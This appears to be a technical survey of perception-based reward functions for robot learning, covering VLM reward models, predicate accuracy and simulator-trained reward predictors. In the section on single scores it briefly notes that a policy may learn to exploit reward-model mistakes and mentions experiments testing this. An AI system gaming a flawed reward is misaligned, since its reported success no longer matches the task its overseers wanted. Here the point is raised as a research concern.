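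Even this drop probably includes errors in planning grasps as well as in finding objects. According to Fu and colleagues' instructions for the code, runs with privileged state need only the server that computes joint angles. The default configuration also starts SAM 3 and Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from depth images. In one trial, the suggested grasp for a red cube was about 65 cm from the cube's estimated position, near the robot's base. Such a grasp ruins the attempt, but it would not affect a "gripper near cube" feature, which needs only the positions of the gripper and the cube.

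In another respect, the comparison may understate how much perception errors would affect a reward. A control program can use observations of the table made once, before the arm moves, but a reward has to return a value throughout the attempt, including when the gripper hides the cube.

### Stacking, wiping and inserting a peg

Fu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write better control programs. They trained it in S1 and tested it in S2 and on a physical Franka arm. The table compares the model's programs with scripts that seven of the researchers wrote and debugged.

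| Source of the program | Lift, simulated | Stack, simulated | Wipe spill, simulated | Lift, real | Stack, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 93% | 73% | 100% | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen before training | 25% | 4% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen after training | 80% | 44% | 93% | 84% | 76% |

CaP-X does its training in S1 because perception and control errors in S2 can make a correct program fail, and the training algorithm would then penalize that program. A reward with a badly grounded predicate can similarly penalize a robot policy for correct behavior.

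The researchers' scripts give the best idea of which tasks are hard with perception, because their code was sound. Stacking had the lowest success rate of the three tasks. It requires two cube positions, while lifting requires one, but this explains only some of the failures. If the robot finds and grips one cube 93% of the time and finds the second equally reliably, stacking should succeed in about 86% of trials. The remaining failures probably happen when the gripper sets the cube down. Wiping is more forgiving because the robot can sweep past the edges of the spill.

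We can learn little about perception from the untrained Qwen's scores. In one of its stacking programs, the robot moved to the green cube and opened its gripper without ever picking up the red one.

Both the researchers' scripts and the trained model succeeded at stacking more often on the real robot than in simulation. Each real rate comes from only 25 trials, but the trained model succeeded in 19 of 25 real trials and 44 of 100 simulated ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. So perception isn't necessarily easier with a simulated camera than with a real one.

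Retrying can compensate for much of this. CaP-Agent0, Fu and colleagues' strongest system, combines programs from three language models and lets them observe the result and try again. Using only low-level functions and perception, it stacked the cubes in 98% of trials and wiped the spill in 100%, but it handed an object from one arm to the other in only 20% and never inserted the peg. Fu and colleagues consider this kind of code brittle for tasks that need continuous feedback during contact, such as insertion and pouring.

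### Predicates that the agents wrote for themselves

Some of these control programs contain code that could be used in a reward almost unchanged. To check whether a grasp had worked, one program located the "red cube" with SAM 3, got its 3D points from the depth image and averaged their heights. It set a "cube is lifted" predicate to true if the average was above 15 cm.

If SAM 3 found no cube, the program set the predicate to false, opened the gripper and started a new grasp. If the robot were holding the cube but its fingers hid it from the camera, the program would treat the missing detection as a failed grasp and drop the cube. A third value, "unknown", would let the robot move to get a better view before deciding whether the grasp failed.

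For the spill, one program first used Molmo, a vision model that points to named things in an image, to locate the "brown spill", then passed that point to SAM 3 to outline the spill. If Molmo failed, the program searched for "stain" and then for "brown liquid". The extra phrases make the program less likely to miss a visible spill, but also more likely to match something else, such as a mark in the wood, after a successful wipe, when it should find nothing.

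Newer detectors can also pick the wrong object, as happened in Language to Rewards. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark with groceries, SAM 3 often marked the can of tomato sauce when prompted for the alphabet soup. With the objects' usual positions swapped, CaP-Agent0 put the soup in the basket in 1 of 50 trials, compared with an average success rate of 22% over ten grocery items. Angled grasps and collisions with other items also caused failures.

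### Feedback in pictures and in words

CaP-X also compared ways of telling the coding model what happened when its program ran. The simplest gave the model only the program's printed output and error messages. Most models did better with this feedback than with a single attempt. They learned to print their own estimates, such as the heights of two cubes, and check them.

Adding the raw camera image to the model's context made the results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that foundation models have trouble using the image while writing a program because they rarely train on code paired with pictures of a robot executing it.

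The third version replaced the image with text from a separate VLM. At the start, the VLM described the scene and the details relevant to the task. After each program ran, it described what had changed since the previous image and whether the robot had completed the task. This version did better than the one with raw images and the one with only printed output. IKER's numbered keypoints similarly helped GPT-4o write better targets by presenting the same scene in an easier form.

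The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it in isolation. Gemini-3-Pro described the images for every coding model, which means many of them also benefited from a stronger model's judgement. To separate the two effects, each coding model would have to describe the images itself.

Wrong judgements about completion remained a problem. Fu and colleagues prompted the coding model to treat missing evidence as failure and to verify every step. CaP-Agent0's average success fell from 68.3% to 65.4%, so the stricter prompt did not make up for weak evidence.

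### Exact state and resets in Embodied First Exam

The best source for a figure on the value of exact state is a newer and much broader study, *Embodied First Exam* (2026). Wang, Wang and colleagues built a test of 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots and ran eight coding agents on a core set of 456 hard ones. Each agent is a language model in a coding tool, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex. It may command the robot's movements directly, write a control program or train a policy.

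Each task has up to three settings. In the Standard setting, the agent receives camera images and readings from the robot's joints, and by default it cannot restart the task. The simulator pauses while the agent thinks. In the Realtime setting, the simulator keeps running. In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the full simulator state and restart any number of times, then submit its best solution.

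| Model | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Realtime (54 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.4% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

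The columns cover different sets of tasks. Of the 391 tasks that have both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% in Privileged and 30% in Standard. The Privileged setting also allows unlimited trial and error, so the 47-point gap can't all be attributed to perception.

Wang and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-6 Astra again on those 391 tasks. To the Standard setting they added a query for the exact state of every object, unlimited restarts with saved states, or both.

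| | Camera and joint readings only | With exact object state |
|---|---|---|
| No added restarts | 28% | 45% |
| Unlimited restarts | 53% | 68% |

Exact state therefore added 17 points without restarts and 15 with them, while restarts added 25 points without exact state and 23 with it. These figures isolate the effect of exact state better than the difference between the Standard and Privileged scores does, though each rests on one attempt per task. Unlike CaP-X's comparison, this one doesn't keep the agent's code the same. In a sample of attempts by all the agents, 61% of those in Standard sent one short movement at a time and checked the sensors before the next, while 82% of those in Privileged computed the motion in a program. Exact state may have helped partly by making it practical to write a program.

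The benefit also depended on how much precision a stage required. Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks that GPT-6 Astra had failed in Standard by the stage at which it failed. A coarse stage needs only a grasp, a region, a container or a change such as an open door. A precise stage needs a tight fit, an exact pose or path, or contact with a moving object. Since some failed tasks would succeed on any second try, they also reran the tasks with neither addition.

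| Stage of the earlier failure | Solved on a second try | Solved with exact state |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (97 failures) | 14% | 34% |
| Precise (91 failures) | 19% | 21% |

Exact positions help least on the tasks that need the most precision, because an exact pose gives the agent the location of a socket but not how the plug will behave when it catches on the edge. Restarts let the agent find this out, and they raised success to 36% on the cases where it had failed at precise tasks.

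Rewarding a precise stage is easier than controlling it, because code can check that a plug is seated without being able to seat it. In one Standard attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 held the front guard of a fan 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis, when it had to be within 5 degrees, and pushing harder moved the whole fan. One line of code could compute that angle from simulator state and give a useful penalty. So a reward for precise stages may still need exact state, even though exact state helps little in controlling them.

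Realtime adds the effect of delay. On the 54 tasks with both tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 in Standard and 17 in Realtime. A camera-based feature describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. If a ball moves at 1 m/s and the program needs a tenth of a second to find it, the position is off by 10 cm by the time the program has it, even if the detector made no error.

### Millimetre positions and slipping grasps

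Combining views from several cameras can reduce the errors of a single camera. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent 14 general tools for seeing and moving, including one that measures objects. On benchmarks without depth images, SAM 3 outlines the object in images from several cameras. Each outline defines a cone of lines from that camera, and the object must lie where the cones overlap. The program computes the object's position, size and grasp angle from this overlap, and estimates the error. From the starting views, it located low, box-like objects to within a few millimetres. For round, hollow or tall objects, a closer view from a wrist camera reduced the error to 1–2 mm.

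When HexaShell's tool has only one view, as in the earlier apple example, it reports that it cannot measure the height and suggests a wrist position for a second view. An error estimate would also be useful in a reward. If a predicate requires a distance below 3 cm and the tool returns 2.9 cm with an error of 3 mm, the program can get another view before it gives the reward.

With these tools and no task-specific instructions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 69.9% of episodes on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. The same model reached 22.5% in the RoboDojo team's own agent. HexaShell also improved the motion commands and error messages, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from perception. Gao and colleagues report that most of the remaining failures come from grasps that slip.

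Written advice helped further, with the same cameras and measuring tools. Gao and colleagues added about a page per task, drawn from earlier runs, on what counts as done, which steps work and which grasp heights to use, and success on RoboDojo's precision tasks rose from 52.5% to 86.25%. As in Embodied First Exam, experience of what happens on contact made a large difference to precise work.

Gao and colleagues also ran HexaShell on real two-armed robots, which succeeded in 76 of 90 episodes. The real version did not yet have the tools that segment and measure objects, so the millimetre figures apply only to simulation. Real robots can still do precise work without exact state, at least when agents have developed their programs through earlier experience. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), such programs succeeded in 221 of 240 real trials over eight tasks, and inserted a charger in all 30 attempts.

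## RL-VLM-F and RoboReward: asking a vision-language model to judge the image

Most of the systems described so far locate objects and then calculate features from their positions. This is awkward for things without a clear position, such as a crumpled cloth or spilled water. A program can instead send the camera image and a description of the goal to a VLM and use the answer as a reward. In 2023 that answer typically measured how well an image matched a sentence. By 2024 it could be a choice between two images, and the reward models of 2026 score whole videos.

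### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. It converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a sentence into another list of the same length. The two lists point in similar directions when the sentence fits the image. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, used this similarity as the reward:

r = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

Here v is the embedding of the current image and u is the embedding of the goal sentence. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

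A simulated humanoid given goals such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" learned to kneel, do the splits, raise its arms and sit in the lotus position. It did not properly learn to stand on one leg, put its hands on its hips or cross its arms. Lindner and colleagues attribute these failures to the CLIP models, and the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest one they tried.

The similarity also depends on things unrelated to the goal. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the reward had a better shape when the simulator rendered the scene with realistic textures. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes rewards of this kind as noisy, inconsistent and heavily dependent on how the task is worded.

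### Choosing the better of two images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks the VLM an easier question: which of two images is closer to the goal? It picks two random images from the robot's attempts and sends the VLM two prompts. The first asks what each image shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second includes the VLM's written answer and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no clear difference. It discards pairs labelled −1. Success was lower on three of the four tasks tested when a single prompt asked for the label.

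The labels train a small neural network that gives any single image a reward r. For images A and B, the network's rewards imply a probability that B is better:

P(B better than A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the network's probability that the image the VLM chose is better. Suppose the network gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.7, so the probability that B is better is 0.62. If the VLM chose B, the loss is 0.47. If it chose A, the loss is 0.97, and training pushes the two rewards towards the opposite order. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the loss, so the network learns to rank images, but no fixed reward value means "finished".

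Training alternates between the policy and the reward network. The policy produces new images, the VLM compares some of them, and the updated network recalculates the rewards for all the stored experience. Three of the seven simulated tasks involved soft objects or liquid:

| Task | Result with RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|
| Fold a cloth diagonally | Closer to a diagonal fold than the other image-based rewards achieved, but worse than training on comparisons made with the simulator's own reward |
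| Straighten a rope | Fully straight, as good as with the simulator's comparisons |
| Carry a glass of water to a target | Reached the target without spilling; with the other image-based rewards, the glass stayed put or spilled a lot |

RL-VLM-F did better than CLIP similarity on all seven tasks, and better than asking the same VLM for a score from 0 to 1. In the drawer task, most of the VLM's scores were 0, so a network trained on them learned to always predict 0. Comparing two images still works here, because one of two nearly closed drawers is usually open a little further.

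The VLM's choices were right more often than wrong on every task, but they were less reliable when the two images showed similar progress. The learned reward was also noisy, dipping many times during an expert's successful attempt at each of three tasks, although in two of them it was highest when the task was most complete. The reward was evidently still good enough to train a policy.

### "Liquid spilled" in an image and in the particle state

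The water task comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SoftGym*, a set of simulated tasks with cloth, rope and fluids. The policy moves a cup along a straight line and controls only how far it moves at each step. The hand-written reward has the form

R = −d − λf

where d is the distance to the target, f is the fraction of the water that has spilled, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As in the earlier pouring tasks, a program can get f by counting particles.

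RL-VLM-F replaces this formula with a written goal, which is for the container to be as close as possible to a red circle without spilling "too many water droplets". Suppose one image shows the container 5 cm from the target with 3% of its water spilled, and another shows it 15 cm away with nothing spilled. With distances in metres, the formula gives −0.05 − 0.03λ for the first and −0.15 for the second, so the first is better if λ is below about 3.3. The written goal has no λ, so the trade-off depends on the VLM's judgment of each pair and may differ from one pair to the next. An engineer who wants fewer spills has to reword the goal and check what changes.

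An image also contains less information about the spill than the particle state does:

| Question | One camera image | Exact particle state |
|---|---|---|
| Has any water left the cup? | Yes, if the droplets are in view and stand out from the table | Yes, if any particle is outside |
| How much? | The visible area of the puddle, but not its depth | The number of particles outside, times the volume of one |
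| Did the last movement spill it? | Impossible to tell without an earlier image | The increase in the count since the previous step |
| Is more about to spill? | Perhaps a tilted water surface, if the cup is transparent | The positions and velocities of the particles near the rim |

For example, 1% of a 250 mL cup is 2.5 mL. On a flat table, that covers 25 cm² if the puddle is 1 mm deep and 50 cm² if it is 0.5 mm deep, so even a perfect outline of the puddle could give twice the true volume. The visible area also excludes droplets behind the cup or on the floor and includes any puddle left from an earlier attempt.

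Knowing when the water spilled helps the policy learn. If the particle count jumps at step 40, the reward falls at step 40, and the training algorithm can connect the penalty to the jerk that caused it. A single image taken at the end could look the same whether the water spilled in one jerk or dripped throughout the attempt.

In the water experiment, the VLM supplied only the reward, while the policy received simulator state, including the height of the water and the amounts inside and outside the cup. Lin and colleagues point out that the amount of water in a cup is hard to obtain in the real world. Their image-only policies fell well short of the best possible score on this task. RL-VLM-F therefore shows that a VLM can replace the spill term in a reward, but a physical robot would still need a way to sense how full its cup is.

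### RoboReward: a score from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a VLM specifically to score robots. They started from Qwen3-VL, an open model, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Given a task description and a video of the whole attempt, it returns one of five scores:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change towards the goal |
| 2 | A small change, but not enough |
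| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements not met |
| 4 | The right place and intent, with one minor requirement missing |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

An experiment in simulation led to this five-level format. Policies trained on a VLM's progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while a VLM trained to answer only "success" or "failure" produced much worse policies. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can label them more consistently.

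Lee and colleagues had too few examples of failure, because most public robot datasets contain successful demonstrations, which would all score 5. They created failure examples from these demonstrations in two ways.

RoboReward reuses some videos with different instructions. For example, one video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. It counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and as no progress if the instruction is to clean the pot. A VLM describes each video, a language model proposes new instructions with scores, and a VLM rejects those that don't match the video.

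They also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction. A video that ends with the pepper halfway to the pot should score lower than the full one.

The dataset also contains attempts from RoboArena, a collection of real robot trials with natural failures and progress scores from people. The full dataset has 45,072 training examples, 6,232 validation examples and 2,831 test examples. A person checked every test example, and the test tasks don't appear in the training data.

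The table gives the average distance between a model's score and the correct one, so lower is better. The overall figure averages the errors on the robot datasets in the test.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
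| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B beat much larger general models, but its overall lead over GPT-5 mini is small. It may also have an advantage on the relabelled and shortened videos, because the same process produced its training data. RoboArena is a better test in that respect, and the lead is wider there. The general models all date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

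Training on the artificial failures lowered the 4B model's overall error from 1.450 to 0.845, although its error on RoboArena hardly changed. Removing only the shortened videos raised the overall error to 1.075. Even with all the training data, accuracy varied a lot between robots. On one dataset from a two-armed robot, RoboReward 8B was off by 1.394 points on average.

### Training real arms with the scores

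Lee and colleagues then used the scores to improve an existing policy on a physical WidowX arm. The policy practised each task for 6,000 steps and received one score at the end of each attempt. For comparison, a person rewarded only successful attempts. The success rates come from 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
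| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

On the monkey task, the policy succeeded 10 times with RoboReward's rewards and 15 times with the person's. That difference could be partly luck, but the improvement from 1 success to 10 is hard to explain by luck. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's average error was only about a quarter of a point higher than RoboReward's, yet its scores barely improved the policy on this task.

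In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used the 4B version of RoboReward for a similar experiment on another arm, and it often gave the maximum score when the robot did something unrelated to the task, such as picking up the wrong object. Because their setup used the score to detect success, these false maximum scores ended attempts early and rewarded the mistakes.

### What changed during 2026

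Robometer adds comparisons back into training. In a successful video, frame t of T can get a progress label of t/T. A failed video has no such obvious labels, because the robot may get close to the goal and then drop the object. But it is easy to label a failed video as worse than a successful one. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to estimate progress and detect success at each frame, and to choose the better of two videos.

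Robometer's training data contain more than a million robot and human attempts, including many failures. They also include parts of successful videos played backwards, with falling progress labels, so that the model learns what undoing a task looks like. When a video shows a different task from the instruction, all its progress labels are zero. When a robot in one test video dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder, Robometer's estimate fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high.

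Liang and colleagues measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and random scores average about 0. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for the 8B version. A version of Robometer trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and also adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

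On a real robot arm, 45 minutes or less of practice with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. People still had to put the objects back between attempts.

Robometer was also better at detecting failures in 100 real attempts. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills. For pouring pebbles, Robometer's F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for RoboReward 4B and 0.25 for GPT-5 mini. Pebbles are easier to see than water, so the scores may be lower for a clear liquid.

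*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) splits the jobs that Robometer combines among three versions of Qwen3-VL 8B. The first compares the current image with an earlier one, the second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third decides whether the task is complete. All the training labels come from the order of frames in successful or demonstration videos.

Training reduced the progress model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302. Always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.273, if the test images are spread evenly over the 11 levels, as the training images are. But a constant answer would be useless as a reward because it doesn't change when the robot makes progress. Wu and colleagues found that the progress scores improved policies in simulation more than the other two kinds of score did. The progress scores also helped on all four real tasks, where they weighted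 the examples that the policy imitated. So a low average error on a test set isn't enough to identify a good reward model, and ranking better attempts above worse ones may matter more.

### Asking about one predicate

All of these models judge the whole task. A program can also ask a VLM about individual predicates, such as "is the drawer open?", and combine the answers itself. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurately VLMs answer such questions when a planning program relies on them. It has two sets of tasks, one with stacks of coloured blocks and one with a simulated household robot. The table gives accuracy on the hardest block tasks.

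| Predicate | GPT-5.2 | Gemma-3 27B | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block is to the right of another | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block is to the left of another | 100% | 97% | 88% |
| Block is on another | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| Block is in a given column | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Block is at the top of its column | 95% | 69% | 54% |

The last predicate is harder because it depends on every other block in the column. "No liquid has spilled" is similar because it depends on the whole table.

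Accuracy was lower in the household. No model reached 90% on whether an object was open, within reach or next to another object. They did better on whether the robot was holding an object or whether one thing was inside another, questions that leave less room for interpretation. Merler and colleagues asked only about predicates visible from the robot's viewpoint and took the rest from the simulator, so a real robot would probably do worse.

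Small errors add up over a long task. An episode can need up to 120 answers, and if each is independently 98% likely to be right, the chance that all 120 are right is about 9%. GPT-5.2 averaged 98% on the hardest block tasks and solved 36% of them. On the hardest household tasks it averaged 82% and solved none. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently improve results.

Average accuracy can also hide bias, because some of the models tended to answer "yes" whatever the image showed, and others "no". If 5 pours in 100 spill, a model that always answers "no" to "has any liquid spilled?" is 95% accurate and misses every spill. Anyone testing a reward predicate should therefore measure its accuracy separately for true and false cases.

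### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a robot has to put a full cup on a shelf. In one attempt, the cup ends up on the shelf, but a third of the water is on the floor. In another, the robot spills nothing but puts the cup down 10 cm short of the shelf. A model using RoboReward's scale could reasonably give both a 3. The reward then favors neither attempt, and an engineer reading the log can't tell whether the robot needs to move more smoothly or reach further.

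A weighted sum of features also produces a single number, but the program can print each term before adding them, as Eureka did in its feedback to GPT-4. Separate features also let the engineer double the penalty for spills by changing one weight. In a visual reward model, the network has learned the relative importance of spilling and reaching the shelf as part of its training.

Separate features also make mistakes easier to find. If a model gives full marks to a robot that picks up the wrong object, the score is the same as for a real success. A program that records "holding something" and "the held object is the red cup" separately at least gives the engineer two answers to check against the video. This matters more when a policy trains on the score, because the policy may learn to exploit such mistakes. The CriticHack experiments test this risk.

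Asking a VLM several named questions restores some of this detail, but it requires more queries and is subject to the error rates that Merler and colleagues measured. For a cup of water, it may make sense to ask the VLM whether there is a puddle and to use a depth camera to compute the distance to the shelf in centimetres.

### How often to ask

In the water task, RL-VLM-F made one comparison every 50 simulation steps, up to a total of 12,000 comparisons, or 24,000 prompts. The small network then computed the reward at every step without calling the VLM again. In the cloth task, a GPT-4V usage quota limited RL-VLM-F to 500 comparisons, which may have contributed to the weaker result.

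RoboReward needs one query per attempt. The WidowX arm practiced each task for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so it made at least 86 attempts per task and query speed hardly mattered. Generating the artificial failures was much slower, with several rounds of description, proposal and checking. Lee and colleagues did this once in advance and trained RoboReward to give its score in a single pass.

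Scoring during an attempt takes more computation. Wu and colleagues query their model every K steps and reuse the answer until the next query. If the robot takes ten steps a second and K is 10, water that spills just after a query can go unpunished for almost a second. A smaller K reduces the delay but requires more queries.

Frequent VLM queries are impractical in large simulations. A VLM that scored one image every tenth of a second would need about 58 days for the 50 million steps of RDA's tabletop training. Krack and colleagues' Rewarding DINO avoids this by training a small model to predict a simulator's rewards from camera images.

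## Rewarding DINO: predicting simulator rewards from camera images

A simulator can render a picture of a scene and compute the exact reward for the same instant, which gives a labelled training example with no human effort. With enough of these examples, a network can learn to estimate the reward from pictures alone and then score camera images of a real table. Privileged state is used here to train the perception model that computes the reward, whereas teacher–student training, as in Text2Touch, uses it to train a better policy.

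### Learning "near" from poses first

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* to teach a robot individual features such as "near", "above" and "upright". They wanted a person to define each feature by labelling examples. But a physical robot has to recognize the feature in a point cloud, the set of 3D points from a depth camera, and a network that takes point clouds as input needs thousands of labelled examples.

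Their method therefore trains two networks. The first is small and learns from scenes that a person has labeled 1 or 0, using the objects' poses and bounding boxes from the simulator as input. The simulator then generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels them all. A larger network learns to predict those labels from the point clouds, and the robot uses only this network.

This saves labels because, in terms of poses, "near" is a simple function of the distance between two positions, so a few hundred examples are enough to find the boundary. That distance is harder to recover from a point cloud, because the points also depend on the objects' shapes, the camera's position and whatever blocks the view. According to Bobu and colleagues, an expert can label 100 scenes in two minutes. At that rate, 500 labels take about ten minutes, while labelling all 80,000 scenes by hand would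 take about 27 hours for each feature.

With 500 labels, the point-cloud network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most of the nine features. Networks trained directly on the labelled point clouds eventually reached about 70% on three simple features but did no better than chance on the six that depend on an object's shape, such as "upright". In these tests, a program that knew the right answers supplied the labels, so real people's labels might give worse results. On a physical Franka arm, the learned features led to good positions even for unfamiliar objects, although the arm sometimes knocked one object into the other.

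The method assumes that a label for the scene is also right for its point cloud. If a box hides the mug, the simulator still has the mug's pose, so the label may still be "near", but the point cloud contains no evidence for that label. Rewarding DINO has the same problem with images.

### From exact rewards to a ranking

Rewarding DINO (Krack et al., March 2026) needs no human labels because the simulator already has a reward formula for each task. Its training data are 770 attempts at 24 tasks (about 32 per task) from Meta-World+, a benchmark in which a simulated arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. Some attempts come from expert policies and others from policies that act at random.

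Two cameras view each scene. DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, converts the images into features, and a pretrained language model converts the goal sentence into an embedding. Both models stay frozen, so training adjusts only a small network that combines their outputs into one score, s.

The network learns from pairs of images, as in RL-VLM-F, but the simulator decides which image is better. Let Δs be the first image's score minus the second's, and let y be 1 if the first image has the higher exact reward and −1 if the second does. The loss for the pair is

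log(1 + exp(−yΔs/τ))

where τ sets how large a score difference has to be before the loss treats it as clear. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the exact rewards are 6.1 and 4.8, so y is 1. If the network scores the images 1.2 and 0.8, Δs is 0.4 and the loss is 0.37. If it gives them the opposite scores, the loss is 1.17. With τ = 1, this is RL-VLM-F's loss.

The rewards 6.1 and 4.8 affect the loss only through their order. Three images with exact rewards of 1, 2 and 10 produce the same labels as three with 1, 9 and 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. In Rewarding DINO, a large difference between two scores means the network is confident about the order, not that one scene is much closer to the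 goal.

Ranking has a practical advantage when tasks use different reward scales, because the network doesn't have to learn those scales as it would to predict reward values. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of rewards for the benchmark. For the pick-and-place task, the older reward peaks at around 1,200 and the newer one at 10.

The disadvantage is that the loss isn't defined for images with equal rewards and, as with RL-VLM-F, no particular score means "finished". Krack and colleagues did not train the network to detect success, but they suggest adding a separate output for it, like Robometer's.

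### How often the ranking is right

On new attempts at the training tasks, the network ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when the two normalized rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. A difference of 0.06 is 0.6 points on a reward that runs from 0 to 10.

Rewarding DINO also reports Kendall's rank correlation within each attempt, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. If there are no ties, 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. The correlation was much lower for random attempts than for expert ones. A random policy rarely gets far, so the exact rewards stay low and close together. This weakness matters for training from scratch because the policy starts by acting at random.

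New wordings of the goal lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but a new task was much harder. When the training data included drawer opening but not drawer closing, pairwise accuracy on drawer closing fell from 93% to 51%, and the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.47. On expert attempts alone, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.72, which still means about 86% of pairs were in the right order.

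Krack and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the exact reward for closing the drawer, which is almost always zero during random attempts, while the network's scores vary. The 51% accuracy may therefore understate how well the network scores drawer closing, but a user with a new task would have no exact reward to check this against.

Another unfamiliar task, closing a door, shows why it helps to learn from a reward formula rather than from the order of frames in a demonstration. The expert first moves the arm away from the door and then pushes it shut. A model that treats later frames as better would reward the robot for backing away. Rewarding DINO's score falls while the arm moves away and peaks when the door closes.

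For the real-robot test, Krack and colleagues trained the reward model on a simulated cube-picking task seen from various camera angles, then used it to score recordings of expert attempts on hardware. They had no exact reward for the real scene, so they could only judge whether the predicted reward curve looked sensible. They did not train a policy on the physical robot.

### Training policies with the predicted reward

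Rewarding DINO trained policies from scratch in simulation on eight of the 24 tasks, for up to a million steps each. It compared three rewards: the exact dense reward, a success signal alone, and the success signal plus the predicted score. The success signal alone was enough for a few tasks, such as closing a window. Most of the others needed either the exact dense reward or the predicted score, and none of the three rewards solved the assembly task.

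The predicted score can therefore replace the exact dense reward on tasks where a success signal alone isn't enough. But the policy still received exact object positions, and the success signal still came from the simulator. A physical robot would have to get both from its sensors.

The predicted score entered the reward as a difference, as GPT-4o's progress measure did in Zhang, Gao and colleagues' method:

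R = success + γs(new image) − s(old image)

where γ is again the discount. The 1999 proof that this form leaves the best policy unchanged, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, covers any score that depends only on the state. The paper also showed that any other kind of addition can change the best policy unless the task meets further conditions.

Krack and colleagues caution that the guarantee doesn't cover their model, because an image shows only part of the state. This seems too cautious for a noise-free simulator with fixed cameras. Each state produces exactly one pair of images, so the score still depends only on the state, even if the score is inaccurate. Without discounting, the differences over an attempt add up to the last score minus the first, so errors in the intermediate scores cancel out, though they can still slow learning by giving the reward at the wrong time.

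Some evidence suggests that labels from simulator state can help a real arm learn. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, generated over 12,000 simulated attempts, many with deliberate failures. For example, the program shifted the grasp target to make the gripper miss. Simulator state determined when each phase of the task began, and the progress labels rose until the failure and then fell. The full dataset also includes almost 3,000 real attempts. When the resulting model's score was added to a method for improving an existing policy, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each result comes from ten trials, so these gains are only two and three extra successes.

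### A dropped cube that still looks held

According to Krack and colleagues, the main weakness is that similar-looking states can have very different rewards. When an object slips from the gripper, the "holding" term becomes false and the exact reward can drop at once. But in the image, the object may move only a pixel or two, or the fingers may hide the change completely.

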